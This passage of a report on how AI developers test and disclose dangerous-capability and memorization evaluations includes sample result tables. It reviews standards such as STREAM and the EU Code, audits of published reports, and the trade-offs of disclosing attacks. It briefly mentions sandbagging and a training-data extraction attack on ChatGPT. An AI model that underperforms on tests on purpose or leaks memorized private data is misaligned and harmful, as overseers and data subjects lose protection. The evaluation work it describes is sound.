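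For the third condition, the testers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 500 public-domain short stories, none of them by an author of the test or control novels. They compared three fine-tuning settings on separate passages and fixed their choice before the final test.

| Condition | Attempts per passage | Training passages reproduced (95% interval) | Controls reproduced | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
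| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0.3% (0.1–0.8%) | 0 of 2,000 | Under $1 |
| Sampling at temperature 1, whole vocabulary | 100 | 0.9% (0.4–1.6%) | 1 of 2,000 | $40 |
| Fine-tuned copy, same sampling | 100 | 5.8% (4.4–7.4%) | 3 of 2,000 | $230, including discarded settings |

Within 100 sampled attempts per passage, the fine-tuned copy reproduced 5.8% of the passages and the original model 0.9%. The intervals account for the grouping of passages by novel. The testers did not measure how often users receive such text in ordinary conversations or test whether the model can write out a whole novel.

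The second and third rows differ only in the weights, so comparing them shows the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing the first and third rows would mix this effect with the effects of sampling and 99 extra attempts.

### Sample report: a harmless capability

*All the numbers in this sample are invented too. Repairing spreadsheets stands in for a hazardous skill.*

The testers used Lark-1 Chat 1.2 through its developer's API with the standard safeguards on, and the model refused none of the tasks. Each of the 60 tasks was to repair a faulty spreadsheet written after the model's training data ended. A program accepted a repair only if every cell matched a hidden answer. The model had ten independent attempts at each task, at temperature 1 and with up to 20,000 tokens per attempt.

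The testers tried eight prompts on 40 other tasks and used the best one here. They didn't fine-tune the model. The work cost $150 and took 30 staff hours. For comparison, six bookkeepers each tried ten of the tasks, with an hour per task, and repaired 72% of them.

| Attempts per task | Solved without tools (95% interval) | Solved with a spreadsheet program (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% (11–26%) | 31% (22–40%) |
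| 3 | 26% (16–36%) | 45% (34–56%) |
| 10 | 33% (22–47%) | 58% (45–71%) |

Lark-1 Chat repaired 58% of the spreadsheets when given a spreadsheet program and ten attempts per task. The success rate was still rising at ten attempts, and fine-tuning might have raised it further, so 58% isn't an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved none of the 12 tasks that involved several linked files. If those 12 are a random sample of such tasks, it could still solve up to 22% of them within ten attempts (a one-sided 95% limit).

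### Existing standards

STREAM is the most detailed standard for public reports, which covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

McCaslin and colleagues give developers partial credit on elicitation for listing the methods used in each test, including prompts, sampling strategy, tools and scaffolding. Full credit also requires describing how the prompts were designed, the fine-tuning dataset, the sampling settings and the limits on time or tokens. Their other criteria cover active safeguards, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the scores and results under alternative conditions. They expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative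 in most cases, since even one dangerous answer can matter.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers the quality of the test. Its Safety and Security chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers who sign the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match both the elicitation abilities of relevant malicious users and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have. Developers also commit to minimising the risk of sandbagging.

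Signatories have to describe their elicitation methods in a report to the EU's AI Office and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, though the Office can ask for more. The samples can reveal common problems such as refusals or misunderstood instructions, but they will often miss rarer ones. If a problem affects 10% of outputs, five random samples will contain no example of it 59% of the time.

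Signing the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce for these models since 2 August 2026.

Other guidance focuses on how to run the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and divides them into three stages, the last being analysis and reporting.

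The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks the institute's researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and share negative results as well as positive ones. Negative results are especially useful for elicitation because they show which methods the testers tried before concluding that a model lacked a skill. The International Network's guidance draws on this work and refers readers to the protocol for more detail on separate tuning data, but it does not cover how to interpret results.

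The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also publishes guidance on testing. McCaslin and colleagues draw on it for several parts of STREAM, including the advice to withhold hazardous information and the use of human experts as a comparison.

A developer could combine these documents by following the NIST and UK guidance when running a test, STREAM when publishing the results and the EU Code when reporting to the regulator. But none of them was written for memorized text. The closest equivalent is Cooper and colleagues' five-part extraction procedure, which doesn't include cost or the number of discarded settings.

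### Do published reports comply?

Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's criteria. The best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially. The highest counts in the other two reports were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of the three reports even partially met the criterion for describing elicitation. None gave an example question or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. But 16 of the 23 criteria were each met at least partially by one or more reports, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another.

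The three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers weren't ignoring it. The reports were also among the most detailed available at the time, so typical reports were probably worse. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The developers have published many reports since.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a wider but shallower comparison of eight developers' reports against the EU Code's elicitation requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described some of their methods, while the entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned". Even OpenAI's report on GPT-5 didn't specify which tests had used custom training, scaffolding or special prompts, so a reader can't tell how much effort was behind a particular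 low score.

Incomplete reporting extends well beyond safety tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outside testers had reported the same result, outside testers supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none.

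The 96.5% may overstate how much developers and testers leave out. Reuel and colleagues took the results from an existing database, so a detail could be in the original report but missing from the database. A combination also counts as incomplete if it lacks only one detail.

Outside checks can't make up for the missing details, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Without the settings, it's hard to tell whether such a difference comes from the elicitation, the grading or a mistake.

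A shorter format, such as the one in *EvalCards* (2025), might get more developers to comply. It puts the benchmark, metric and prompting configuration next to each score. Reporting these would fix some of the most common omissions, but a safety claim also depends on the query budget, the safeguards and the methods that failed.

### Disclosure without publishing an attack

Full disclosure lets other researchers repeat a test, find mistakes and try the same method on other models. It can also give attackers a working jailbreak or instructions for fine-tuning a dangerous model. But most items in the reporting list carry little risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a tester ran each of 60 tasks ten times at temperature 1. The dangerous parts are usually the exact adversarial prompts, the hazardous training data and the outputs.

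The case for disclosing the elicitation method is strongest when the result is low. If a model reproduces 400 consecutive words of a book, the output is good evidence of memorization even if the researchers withhold the prompt, as long as they show that the prompt didn't contain the text. But if a developer reports that a model failed a hazardous task, the strength of the evidence that the model can't do it depends almost entirely on how hard the testers tried. Methods that failed are also generally less useful to attackers than methods that worked, so there is less reason to keep them secret.

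McCaslin and colleagues suggest redacting the sensitive details and sharing them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms publicly that the testing was sound. Similarly, under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public may get a summary without details that could weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

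Readers then have to trust the third party. Its statement is more useful if it specifies what the reviewers checked, for example that they saw all the prompts, reran a random sample of the tasks and found no stronger method in a week of trying. Developers should also say which details they withhold for safety and which for commercial reasons, because Reed and colleagues note that either could explain the omissions.

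Researchers can also wait before publishing an attack, as some did when they gave OpenAI 90 days to address the repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT emit training data. Waiting works for a hosted model that the developer can fix, but much less well for published weights, because people can keep using the vulnerable copies. There may therefore be a case for never publishing an attack on such a model in full.

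Another option is to publish the complete procedure for harmless targets. A researcher who has extracted private emails could release code that runs the same test on public-domain novels, along with the match lengths and error rates for the emails. Others could then check the method without seeing anyone's personal details, but only someone with access to the private data could confirm the email results.
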